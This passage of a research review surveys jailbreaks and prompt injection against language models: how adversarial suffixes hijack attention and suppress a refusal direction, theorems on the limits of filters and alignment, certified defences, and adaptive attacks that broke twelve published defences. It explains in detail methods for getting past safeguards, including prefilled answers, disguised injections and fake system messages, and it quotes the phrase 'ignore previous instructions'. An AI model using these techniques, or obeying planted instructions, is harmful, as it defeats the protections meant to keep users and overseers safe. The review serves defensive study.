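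Transfer looks like a weaker argument against open weights than it did in 2023. Gibberish suffixes found on a small open model now rarely work on the best closed models, and readable attacks don't need gradients, so an attacker could develop many of them without access to any model's weights. Companies could give selected researchers private access to weights, but independent checks like the one by Meade and colleagues would then depend on the companies' permission.

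The danger from the open models themselves is a stronger argument. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) got harmful help from that open model on up to 99.4% of requests by writing the opening of its answer. An attacker who can get what they want from a capable open model doesn't need an attack that also works on a closed one.

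## What happens inside an attacked model

A suffix that looks like noise can still change a model's reply, because the model converts every token into numbers that help determine the next token. Some researchers explain the effect by studying what safety training doesn't cover and what successful strings have in common. Others trace how a suffix changes the computation inside small open models.

### Gaps in safety training

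*Jailbroken* proposes two explanations. One is competing objectives. Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and an attacker can write a prompt in which these goals conflict. The other is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its abilities from a huge and varied body of text, but safety training covers far fewer kinds of input, so the model can follow some requests that it never learned to refuse.

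The team tested competing objectives with pairs of similar prompts, using 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of the requests when the prompt told it to open with an agreeable phrase, and to 6% when the required opening was just "Hello!". Another prompt banned the usual wording of a refusal and succeeded for 25% of requests, while a version with the rules reversed never succeeded. The first difference is only seven requests against two and could be chance, but the second is eight against none, which is stronger evidence.

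To test mismatched generalisation, the team sent requests in Base64, an encoding that turns data into letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of them. GPT-3.5 did so for 3%, mostly because it couldn't read the encoding. The more capable model was therefore more vulnerable. The team argues that larger models alone won't solve either problem, because each new ability needs its own safety training and the conflict between goals comes from how developers train models. Training against known attacks also has limits. Claude v1.3 refused every request that came with a role-play attack, but at least one of the 28 attacks worked for each of the 32 requests.

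*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining techniques that a model resists separately, on the theory that the combination is less like anything in its safety training. It reports evidence for this theory.

Both explanations fit optimised suffixes. The target opening makes refusing conflict with continuing the text, and safety training is unlikely to have included strings of broken code. But *Jailbroken* couldn't examine the training of GPT-4 or Claude, so its evidence is indirect. The explanations would also fit almost any successful attack in hindsight, and they don't predict which of 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes will work.

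### Patterns in the strings

Geiping and colleagues looked for common features in the strings their searches found. Many imitate code, and the model seems to respond as if it were running a program, where the rules of polite conversation don't apply. Others switch between languages, often using German, Russian or Chinese words. The refund attacks contain many invented names, which the team interprets as appeals to authority.

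Some strings seem to make the model treat the start of its own reply as part of the user's message. They contain pieces that resemble the markers between the message and the reply, or they open a bracket and never close it. The model often produces the forbidden text, closes the bracket and then behaves normally again.

The attack strings also contain glitch tokens, which result from how developers build a tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. A string that is common in the text used to build the tokeniser gets its own token, but if that string is rare in the model's training text, the model learns little about it. Such tokens caused bizarre replies in GPT-3 until OpenAI patched the worst of them. Geiping and colleagues found some in Llama 2, including "Mediabestanden" (Dutch for "media files"), by counting which tokens appeared most often in their attacks. They say developers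 could prevent the problem by checking the tokeniser or building it from better text.

They found no evidence that any of these features is necessary. A string made only of non-Latin characters and symbols still got Llama 2 to swear. When they removed code tokens from the search for system-prompt attacks, the attacks became less effective but still worked. Counting tokens also can't show what each one does, because a search may keep a useless token if no replacement it tried was better.

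### Measurements and interventions

A language model processes text in layers. Each token has an activation, a long list of numbers that starts as the token's embedding and changes from layer to layer. Attention brings information from earlier tokens into a later token's activation. No other step moves information between tokens, so a suffix can influence the reply only through attention.

Chat software puts marker tokens before the model's reply. The model predicts the first token of that reply from the activation at the last marker, which is why many studies examine that position.

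Researchers can measure how activations differ between successful and failed attacks, but the difference may be a side effect. They get stronger evidence from an intervention, in which they change an activation while the model is running and see whether the reply changes. They also need a control, since any large enough disturbance may change the reply.

### A direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. For each model they computed

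refusal direction = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

The result is a direction, a list of numbers that describes how the activations move when a request is harmful. Suppressing the activations' component along this direction made the models comply with many harmful requests they normally refused. Strengthening it made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Suppressing the direction hardly changed most scores for knowledge and reasoning, so the intervention had not simply broken the models.

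The same paper's evidence about suffixes is weaker because it comes from one suffix in one model. The team ran 128 harmful requests through Qwen 1.8B with a suffix that worked on that model, with a random string of the same length, and with nothing added. The refusal direction was strongly present for the plain requests and for those with random strings, but with the adversarial suffix it fell to about the level of harmless requests.

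Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, used far more data, with 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four open models. They measured how far each suffix moves a request away from refusal:

push = (activation without suffix · refusal direction) − (activation with suffix · refusal direction)

Suffixes with a larger push were more likely to work on requests and models they weren't optimised for. Requests that activated the refusal direction less were also easier to attack. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained at most 5% of the variation in whether a suffix carried over from one to the other.

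These are mostly correlations, and we should expect some correlation because a model about to comply will probably have activations that look less like refusal. But the team also used the findings to improve existing attacks, which is some evidence of a causal link. In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) made the refusal direction itself the target of the search. Their attack worked better when they suppressed the direction throughout the model than when they did so at a single layer and position. Larger models resisted both this attack and ordinary suffixes, though Cakar, Guan and Kehe had limited computing power.

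Later studies have revised the claim that there is only one direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal in three models. The kinds covered harmful requests, incomplete questions and things the model can't do. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, most pairs of directions scored between 0.4 and 0.6.

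Strengthening any of the eleven directions nevertheless had nearly the same effect. Gemma 2 refused at least 92% of both harmful and harmless requests, and the refusals differed mainly in style. With some directions the model stressed that it wasn't human, and with others it gave a short, confused reply. Suppressing one direction at a time changed at most 14% of Gemma's refusals of harmful requests, whereas suppressing a direction drawn from all eleven kinds of refusal changed 81%. Joad and colleagues conclude that the different kinds of refusal share a core of internal features and also have some of their own. Strengthening the direction is unattractive as a defence because it blocks harmless requests almost as often as harmful ones.

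Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. They also cite a 2023 paper by Zou and others (not the GCG paper), which found that suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Both results can be true if the model represents harmfulness and refusal separately. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, describes work by Zhao and others (2025) that found a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the markers after it. Under some jailbreaks, the model still represented the request as harmful but didn't refuse. *Minionese* also cites Wollschläger and others (2025), who found families of directions that can control refusal.

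A single direction is still a useful approximation. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (November 2026) computes one the same way for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and checks it by strengthening and suppressing it.

### How suffixes take over attention

Arditi and colleagues also looked at how their suffix weakened the refusal direction. They picked the eight attention heads that contributed most to this direction. These heads normally draw on the harmful request, but with the suffix present they drew mainly on the suffix.

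Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif tested this with interventions, mainly on Gemma 2 2B, in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025). They took 1,000 successful GCG attacks and blocked the suffix's influence on one later part of the text at a time. When they blocked its influence on the markers before the reply, nearly every attack failed. Blocking its influence on other parts only occasionally made a difference.

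To check whether the suffix needed this route only to produce the agreeable opening, the team supplied the opening and repeated the test. For most suffixes, blocking the route still stopped more than 60% of the attacks, so the suffix does more than produce that opening.

They also tested the reverse by pairing 300 failed attacks with successful ones on the same requests and copying the attention output at the markers from each successful run into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded, even though the failed suffix was still in the prompt. The route is therefore necessary for these attacks and often sufficient.

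To measure how much a suffix contributes at the last marker, the team computed

suffix's share = (suffix's contribution · total attention output) ÷ (total attention output · total attention output)

The shares of all the tokens add up to 1. In the upper half of the model, GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the share of other added text, including handwritten jailbreaks, and the request's share was unusually small. This may explain why the refusal direction weakens, because little information about the harmful request reaches the point where the reply begins.

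Across 350 suffixes, those with a larger share in one of the later-middle layers also tended to be more universal, meaning they worked on more requests, with a correlation of 0.55. The pattern held even among failed attempts, so it isn't just a by-product of success. When the team changed the search to favour a larger share, the average proportion of requests a suffix worked on rose from 11% to 21% on Gemma and from 2% to 9% on Llama 3.1. On Qwen2.5 it rose only from 35% to 39%, which is close to the variation between runs.

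Ben-Tov and colleagues also used the finding to build a defence, which weakens the strongest 1% of the influences that the user's message has on the markers. On a set of GCG attacks that had succeeded 60% of the time, success fell to 9% on Gemma, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1, while scores for general ability fell by about two percentage points at most. However, these suffixes were not optimised against the defended models.

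The depth at which a model becomes vulnerable varies between models. Najmuldeen and Mousavi ran GCG against models that can answer from an intermediate layer. On Llama 3, attacks succeeded in 2% to 4% of cases at layer 15 and 28% at full depth. On Llama 2, the success rate rose from 36% at layer 15 to 44% at full depth on one set of requests, and from 46% to 54% on another. Llama 3's low rate at layer 15 may partly reflect a lack of ability, since that version scored only 31% on a standard multiple-choice knowledge test, where guessing gives about 25%. But the layer-18 version scored 61%, almost the same as the full model, and attacks on it still succeeded in at most 12% of cases.

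### Why the first words matter

Qi and colleagues compared models before and after safety training and found that it mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. To test whether this causes the vulnerability, they trained Llama 2 further on 256 harmful requests. In about half of the training examples, the reply began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then turned into a refusal.

| Attack on Llama 2 | Success before | Success after |
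|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| GCG suffix, Qi and colleagues' own requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| No added text, varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

This supports their explanation, though ordinary refusals made up the other half of the training cases and may account for some of the improvement. Supplied openings almost stopped working, but GCG suffixes still succeeded nearly a fifth of the time. That fits Ben-Tov and colleagues' finding that a suffix affects more than the opening.

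*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) supports the link between depth and robustness. Its training method suppresses unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 of a reply 2.7 times as strongly as standard training does, and the resulting models better resist attacks that supply the opening of the reply.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) examines why supplying the opening of a model's reply works as an attack, mostly in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. The opening cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. The model processes the request before the opening, and later tokens can't change the request's activations, so the opening can't have hidden the harm in them. A simple classifier reading those activations could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly.

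Kwon then tried to restore refusal by adding the model's harmfulness direction to the activations during the reply. Adding it over the first half of the reply brought the refusal rate back to 42%, about the same as adding it throughout (41%). Adding it at double strength over the second half brought the rate to only 6%. In a related test on new requests, adding the harmfulness direction restored 42% of refusals and adding random directions restored 13%, so part of the effect comes from disturbing the activations in any direction.

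Another of Kwon's interventions shows why controls matter. Replacing the whole activation at the start of the reply with one from a harmful request restored refusal every time, but so did replacing it with one from a harmless request. The restored refusals are therefore not strong evidence for a harm signal. Apparently, any replacement stopped the supplied opening from suppressing refusal.

The supplied opening's effect on the reply doesn't seem to depend on safety training. In a version of the model without such training, blocking attention from the early reply to the opening reduced harmful continuations from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of other attention had no effect. This fits the argument in *Jailbroken* that a model's original training on text favours continuing a reply over abruptly reversing it. These experiments used small models and supplied openings, so they don't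 show that suffixes work the same way.

One possible defence is to check the model's activations as well as its words. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) takes the markers that normally precede a reply and inserts them partway through it. The model's activations at those markers separate harmful from harmless text much more clearly than those at the reply's own tokens. Kwon suggests reading the activations at the end of the prompt, which an opening supplied for the reply can't alter. But Kwon's classifier flagged 12% of harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous, and its confidence was much lower on harmful requests worded differently from its training examples. An adversarial suffix can also change the activations that the classifier reads, because the suffix is part of the prompt.

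## What theory proves about prevention

Most theorems about jailbreaks describe conditions under which some attack always gets through. A few defences come with proofs that they work, usually against one narrow kind of attack.

### Bringing out a suppressed behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that if safety training makes a behaviour rare without removing it, a long enough prompt can bring it back. They describe the model as a mixture of a good and a bad component:

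P(text) = α × P_bad(text) + (1 − α) × P_good(text)

Here α is the weight of the bad component before the model receives a prompt. The components could correspond to different sources in the training data, such as polite and abusive web pages.

A prompt changes the weights according to Bayes' rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker writes sentences that are each ten times as likely under the bad component as under the good one. After n sentences, the weight of the bad component is

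α × 10ⁿ ÷ (α × 10ⁿ + 1 − α)

| Attacker's sentences | Bad component starts at 1 in 1,000 | Bad component starts at 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 3 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 99% | 9% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 8 | over 99.99% | 99% |

If training makes the bad component a thousand times rarer, this attacker needs only three more sentences, because each sentence multiplies the odds by ten.

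In general, the theorem guarantees a successful prompt of

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences

where β is the average amount of evidence each sentence gives for the bad component, on a logarithmic scale, and ε is how close the model's behaviour must come to that component's. In the example, β is log 10, or 2.3. With α at 1 in 1,000 and ε at 0.01, the formula gives 5.6, so six sentences are enough.

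The proof builds the prompt by drawing sentences from the bad component. With some extra assumptions, it also applies to models with common safeguards. A system prompt that asks for good behaviour shifts weight to the good component, so the attack has to grow in proportion to the system prompt's length. Polite replies from the model have the same effect during a conversation. If the developer generates n replies and shows the best one, the attacker needs only (log n)/β more sentences.

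The theorem requires more than a non-zero probability of the behaviour, although people often summarise it as if that were enough. The bad component must stay bad after every possible prompt, and text drawn from it must keep providing evidence that it came from that component, however long the text gets. If a model misbehaved at random in one sentence out of a million, whatever came before, the probability of misbehaviour would be non-zero, but no prompt could increase it. Real models adapt to context, so the assumptions are plausible for traits such as rudeness, but it is less clear that they hold for a specific piece of dangerous knowledge.

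The guarantee also covers only the model's next sentence. This limit matters little for an insult but a great deal for a long set of instructions. The prompts in the proof are openly bad text, so an input filter might catch them. The theorem also doesn't explain why gibberish suffixes work.

Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Nobody can extract a bad component from a real model, so they trained a copy to be disagreeable and used its sentences as prompts. The original model turned disagreeable after roughly three sentences, and an instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. For this trait and for hostility to immigration, they estimated that α was between about 1 in 70 million and 1 in 10 trillion. Their estimate of β was five times as high for the safety-trained model as for the version without safety training. They conjecture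 that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out.

### Attack length and target length

Forcing a model to produce a particular string is a different task from bringing out a general behaviour. A target string's loss grows roughly in proportion to its length. If each attack token can lower the loss by a fixed amount, the attack's length must also grow in proportion to the target's.

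This fits the noisy results of Geiping and colleagues' digit experiment, where 256 attack tokens could force a model to output a 15-digit number and longer numbers needed longer attacks. If attacks must grow faster than their targets, the limit on how much text a model can process at once also limits how much text an attacker can make it produce.

In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) attacked models by changing their activations instead of their input tokens. In models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the number of output tokens he could control grew in proportion to the number of input positions whose activations he changed. Changing the activations at a single position could control about 100 output tokens. Replacing input tokens was far less effective, taking about eight attack tokens to control one output token on a 70-million-parameter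 model. But a token carries much less information than a full set of activations, and per bit the two methods differed in effectiveness by less than a factor of two.

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves by counting that, for any model and question, short prompts can't produce every long answer. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ prompts of 20 tokens and 10¹⁸⁰ strings of 40 tokens. Each prompt can give at most one of those strings a probability above one half, so almost all 40-token strings are out of reach of any 20-token attack, even on a model with no safety training.

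Most of those strings are gibberish, and attackers seldom want them. Familiar text can be much easier to elicit. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) divides the length of a text by the length of the shortest prompt that makes a model reproduce it exactly. A four-token prompt was enough to produce the 12 tokens of "To be or not to be, that is the question." *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that this prompt already contained the opening words, but also shows an optimised prompt that is shorter than its target and doesn't reuse the target's words. A model needs only a cue to reproduce text it has memorised, and may need little more to answer a harmful request if it knows how.

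Yu and colleagues also prove that a short prompt's average effect per token approaches zero as the answer gets longer. This does not rule out attacks, because the theorem measures the effect on each token given the earlier part of the answer. Safety training mostly affects the first few tokens, so an attacker may need to influence only those.

### Judging text by its meaning

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, ask whether any filter can reliably decide if a text's meaning is acceptable. Their first argument uses Rice's theorem, which rules out any algorithm that can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

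The proof works by adding a forbidden action to the end of an arbitrary program. A perfect filter would have to work out whether the program ever reaches that action, which means deciding whether the original program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and handle texts of limited length. They cite malware detection as evidence that the problem is still hard in practice. Rice's theorem also allows a cautious filter that blocks every program it can't verify, but such a filter would block many harmless programs too.

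Their second result does apply to texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation the user describes, such as a cipher, and that an encoded forbidden text is still forbidden if the user can decode it. A filter that checks only the output must then permit everything or nothing.

To see why, suppose the filter permits "the weather is fine" and forbids a certain recipe. Some reversible code turns the recipe into "the weather is fine". The filter can't tell whether the user has that code, so to be safe it must forbid "the weather is fine" too. The same argument applies to every permitted text.

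This proof relies on an odd kind of code, such as one made to turn a particular recipe into a short remark about the weather. That code has to contain the recipe, so its owner gains nothing from the model. Someone who doesn't know the recipe needs a general cipher, as Glukhov and colleagues recognise, but a simple cipher's output looks like gibberish, which a filter can block. The model must also encode the text without mistakes, which many models can't do reliably alone, though a tool that runs programs would help.

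A user can also split a forbidden task into harmless parts, request them in separate conversations and combine the results. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files, because encryption by itself is an ordinary function. The user has to know how the parts fit together, but a filter that checks one reply at a time never checks the combined result. The researchers conclude that providers should treat this as a security problem, controlling access and monitoring users as well as filtering text.

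### Filters weaker than the model they guard

A hidden message can look like ordinary text. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models, a filter can't distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model. They assume that the filter has no access to the model's internals and that time-lock puzzles exist. Such a puzzle is quick to make, but solving it takes a set amount of computation that extra processors can't speed up.

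The attacker locks a harmful instruction inside a puzzle and hides the puzzle in ordinary-looking text. Text-generating programs normally use random numbers to choose among likely words. The attacker's program uses the puzzle instead, and because the puzzle looks random, the text still looks ordinary. The model has enough time to recover the puzzle, solve it and follow the instruction, but the filter doesn't have enough time to solve it.

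The theorem shows that such a model can exist, and the one in the proof has the decoding procedure built in. Ball and colleagues admit that this model is contrived, but they argue that attacks which looked artificial have later caused real damage, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts. That is a good reason to worry about a model from an untrusted developer, who might build in such a procedure, but a much weaker reason to worry about an ordinary model whose developer is trying to make it safe.

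Two further theorems cover models that cooperate with the attacker through a shared secret or a public key. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, filters fail in these cases even if they have much more computing time than the model.

For filters that check the model's replies, the proof assumes a measure of harm that neither the model nor the filter can consult. Under this assumption, some models can produce harmful replies that no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. Ball and colleagues concede that a filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. The theorem therefore matters less for an explicit bomb recipe than for another of their examples, a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients.

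The theorems support the claim that a filter using little compute can't come with a guarantee that holds for every possible model. This is narrower than the paper's conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. The theorems don't cover filters that read the model's activations.

Recent work has extended such arguments to prompt injection. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same way and don't enforce a separation between them. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) gives an informal argument that depends less on how the model works. An email might ask an agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday. The agent should confirm if the claim is true, but if it confirms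 and the claim is false, it has fallen for an attack. A human assistant would face the same problem but could phone the client. An agent that can't check the claim must sometimes either obey a liar or ignore an honest sender.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves an impossibility result for protective software that responds smoothly to small changes in the input and keeps the model useful. The theorem doesn't apply to safety training, changes to the model's design or human review, or to filters that block everything above a threshold, since these don't respond smoothly. The paper warns against concluding that defence is futile. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves a positive result, a machine-checked guarantee for certain agents that lose risky tools once they read untrusted text.

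### Certified defences

Attackers often break defences that did well in their original tests. A certified defence comes with a proof that it works against every attack of a specified kind, including attacks nobody has tried.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) describes a defence called erase-and-check. To guard against suffixes of up to 20 tokens, erase-and-check removes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to 20. A safety filter checks the full prompt and each shortened version, and the defence blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker has added a suffix of at most 20 tokens, one of the shortened versions is exactly the original request, so the attack fails whenever the filter would flag that request on its own.

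The proof holds for any suffix within the limit, however it was found. But it gives no protection if the attacker uses a 21-token suffix, rewords the request as a story, or makes a request the filter would have missed even without a suffix.

The main drawback is running time. Defending against suffixes of up to 20 tokens takes 21 checks, but if the attacker can scatter 20 tokens anywhere in a 100-token prompt, there are more than 10²⁰ combinations to check. More checks also mean more false alarms. If each check wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text independently, 21 checks would block 19% of harmless prompts. Real checks overlap, so the figure should be lower, but accuracy on safe prompts did fall in the paper's experiments as the erased length grew.

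Randomised smoothing relies on the fragility of many optimised suffixes. SmoothLLM, the best-known version for language models, makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, runs the model on all of them and follows the majority. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives its guarantee. If each of N copies independently has a probability a of defeating the attack, the defence holds with probability

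Σ C(N, t) × aᵗ × (1 − a)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over every t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and a = 0.8, the defence holds 99.4% of the time. With a = 0.4, it holds only 37% of the time, which is worse than using a single altered copy.

To calculate a, the proof assumes that the suffix always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds. In tests with GCG and PAIR, success rates fell gradually as more characters changed. The paper instead assumes only that the attack fails with at least some stated probability, which gives a weaker but more realistic guarantee. Both guarantees depend on how easily character changes break the attack, and an attacker can look for one that survives more changes.

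Another kind of smoothing avoids that assumption by deleting most of the text. If a prompt has n tokens, the attacker controls r of them, and each copy keeps k tokens at random, the chance that a copy contains none of the attacker's tokens is

C(n − r, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Suppose the prompt has 100 tokens and each copy keeps ten at random. If the attacker controls five tokens, 58% of copies are clean, meaning they contain none of the attacker's tokens, so clean copies can decide the vote. If the attacker controls 20, only about 10% are clean. To get a clean majority, the defence could keep at most three tokens per copy, and few requests make sense in three tokens.

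Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, reduce this loss of usefulness by training the model to cope with missing text and by never deleting the fixed structural part of the prompt. On Llama 3, the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. The model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless tasks, compared with 74.3% for methods that alter characters. The fall in attack success was measured in tests, while the proof covers only attacks that change up to a fixed number of tokens. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) instead tries to preserve usefulness by repairing the text after disturbing it.

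### Attackers with limited time and money

A proof that an attack exists doesn't show that anyone can find it. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable prompt exists is NP-complete, even for one question and one desired answer. This makes it as hard as a large family of puzzles for which nobody knows a fast general method. Their proof builds a model in which the right prompt exists exactly when a given logic puzzle has a solution.

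This hardness result protects real models very little, because it concerns the hardest cases and an attacker needs only an easy one. GCG often finds a working suffix for an open model within half an hour. The result also limits defenders, because a fast method that could certify any model as free of adversarial prompts would solve the same puzzles.

Limits on an attacker's computing power can sometimes help defenders. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) proves that, for certain specially built classifiers, attackers with limited computing power are much less likely to find small harmful changes to an input than attackers with unlimited power. Cryptography relies on the same kind of gap, since a code is secure if breaking it would take too long. But the proof covers only those classifiers, and no such guarantee exists for a language model in ordinary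 use.

Without a proof, researchers can at least measure how much computation attacks require, as Jain and colleagues proposed. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) counted the arithmetic operations needed to succeed on half of 200 harmful requests, with at most ten attempts at each. They compared a short GCG search, PAIR and a set of ready-made jailbreak templates, and used a Llama model to judge success. The table gives trillions of operations per request.

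| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 400 | 39 | 23 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | Not reached | 31 | 21 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights, extra safety training | 189 | 45 | 25 |

Attacking the larger Qwen2.5 model instead of the smaller one took twenty times as much effort with GCG, but less than three times as much with templates. Extra safety training on Qwen3 made PAIR and templates take more effort but made GCG more effective. An attacker can choose the easiest method, so a defence that makes only one method harder adds little security.

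Ehghaghi and colleagues want defenders to make attacks require more computation than realistic attackers can manage, but attacks on these small open models require far less. Even GCG, the most computationally demanding of the three methods, took at most about three minutes per request on one graphics processor.

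## Defences re-tested by attackers who adapt

Few defences come with a proof, so the evidence for most comes from experiments in which researchers attack the defended model. Many of these tests are static, meaning they use a fixed list of known attack strings. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and changes the attack after seeing the result of each attempt. A filter that blocks the phrase "ignore previous instructions" will score perfectly on a list of attacks that all contain it, but an attacker who knows about the filter will use other words.

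Security engineers normally assume that attackers know everything about a system except its keys and passwords, because they can't count on the design staying secret. Researchers working on image classifiers had to relearn this. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts that many image defences looked robust against fixed attacks until a 2018 study adapted the attacks to them. In 2020, another study broke thirteen defences whose designers had already tested them against adaptive attacks.

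In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues argued that researchers working on language models had forgotten this lesson. Most papers on defences tested them with old jailbreak prompts, or with a standard attack such as GCG without adapting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues considered this worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier.

### Twelve defences under attack

The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences using existing kinds of attack. Each method repeats a loop of proposing texts, scoring them, selecting the best and using the results to propose better ones. The team used gradients, reinforcement learning, a search run by a language model, and human attackers, and chose the methods they expected to work against each defence.

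In the search, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote eight new candidates per round after reading earlier attempts and the target's responses. It could send up to 800 queries per scenario. Another model scored each attempt from 1 to 10 so the search could build on partial progress. The reinforcement-learning attacker started as a model with no safety training and received the methodology section of the paper that described the defence. For the human attacks, the team ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

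Most of the prompt-injection tests used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles email, files and bookings. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out an instruction planted in something it reads. A program checks this by inspecting the simulated accounts and files.

**Prompting defences** add text to the prompt. Spotlighting marks off untrusted text with special symbols, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on task. Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. A common trick was to present the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could help the user. Repeating the user's request doesn't prevent this, because the agent carries out the attacker's task in order to fulfil that request.

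A third prompting defence, RPO, adds text optimised to block jailbreaks. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded against it 98% of the time, and GCG attacks 96%.

**Training defences** use examples of attacks to teach the model to resist them. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) put untrusted text in a separate type of message and trained the model to ignore any instructions there. Each training example was an ordinary task with an instruction from another task inserted, usually at the start or end of the data. The model learned to prefer a reply to the real task over a reply to the inserted one. On AgentDojo's static attacks, this cut the attacks' success rate from 14.7% to about 2%. Nasr and colleagues' search raised it to 96%.

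StruQ, an earlier defence of the same type, failed in every case tested. Most of the successful attacks on these defences imitated system messages. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to produce meaningless text when it encounters unsafe content, failed for 100% of the HarmBench requests. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), other researchers had already reached a 100% success rate against it by making three changes to an attack from its original evaluation. The earlier attack altered the model's embeddings directly, whereas the newer one used text that anybody could type.

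**Detectors** are separate models that look for injections and block them. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the search succeeded at least 90% of the time against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Many of the successful texts read like dull office notes about a company procedure. A detector given such a note out of context can't block it without also blocking many genuine ones. The search received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a real attacker might not have.

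**Hidden-signal defences** rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel instructs a second model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text, and treats the text as an attack if the model doesn't repeat the key. The reinforcement-learning attacker got past it by redefining the terms of the user's task, so that a model asked to judge the sentiment of a message instead classified it as spam or not spam.

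MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action both times, the untrusted text probably caused it. On a Llama 3.3 model, the search got past MELON 76% of the time without a description of the defence, by chance finding texts that worked only in the first run. With a description, it soon began producing injections that took effect only under the real request, and the rate rose to 95%.

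### What the averages hide

The results varied with the model behind the defence. The table shows the share of attacks on AgentDojo that succeeded and the share of harmless tasks that the Gemini agent still completed.

| Defence | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Harmless tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
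| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
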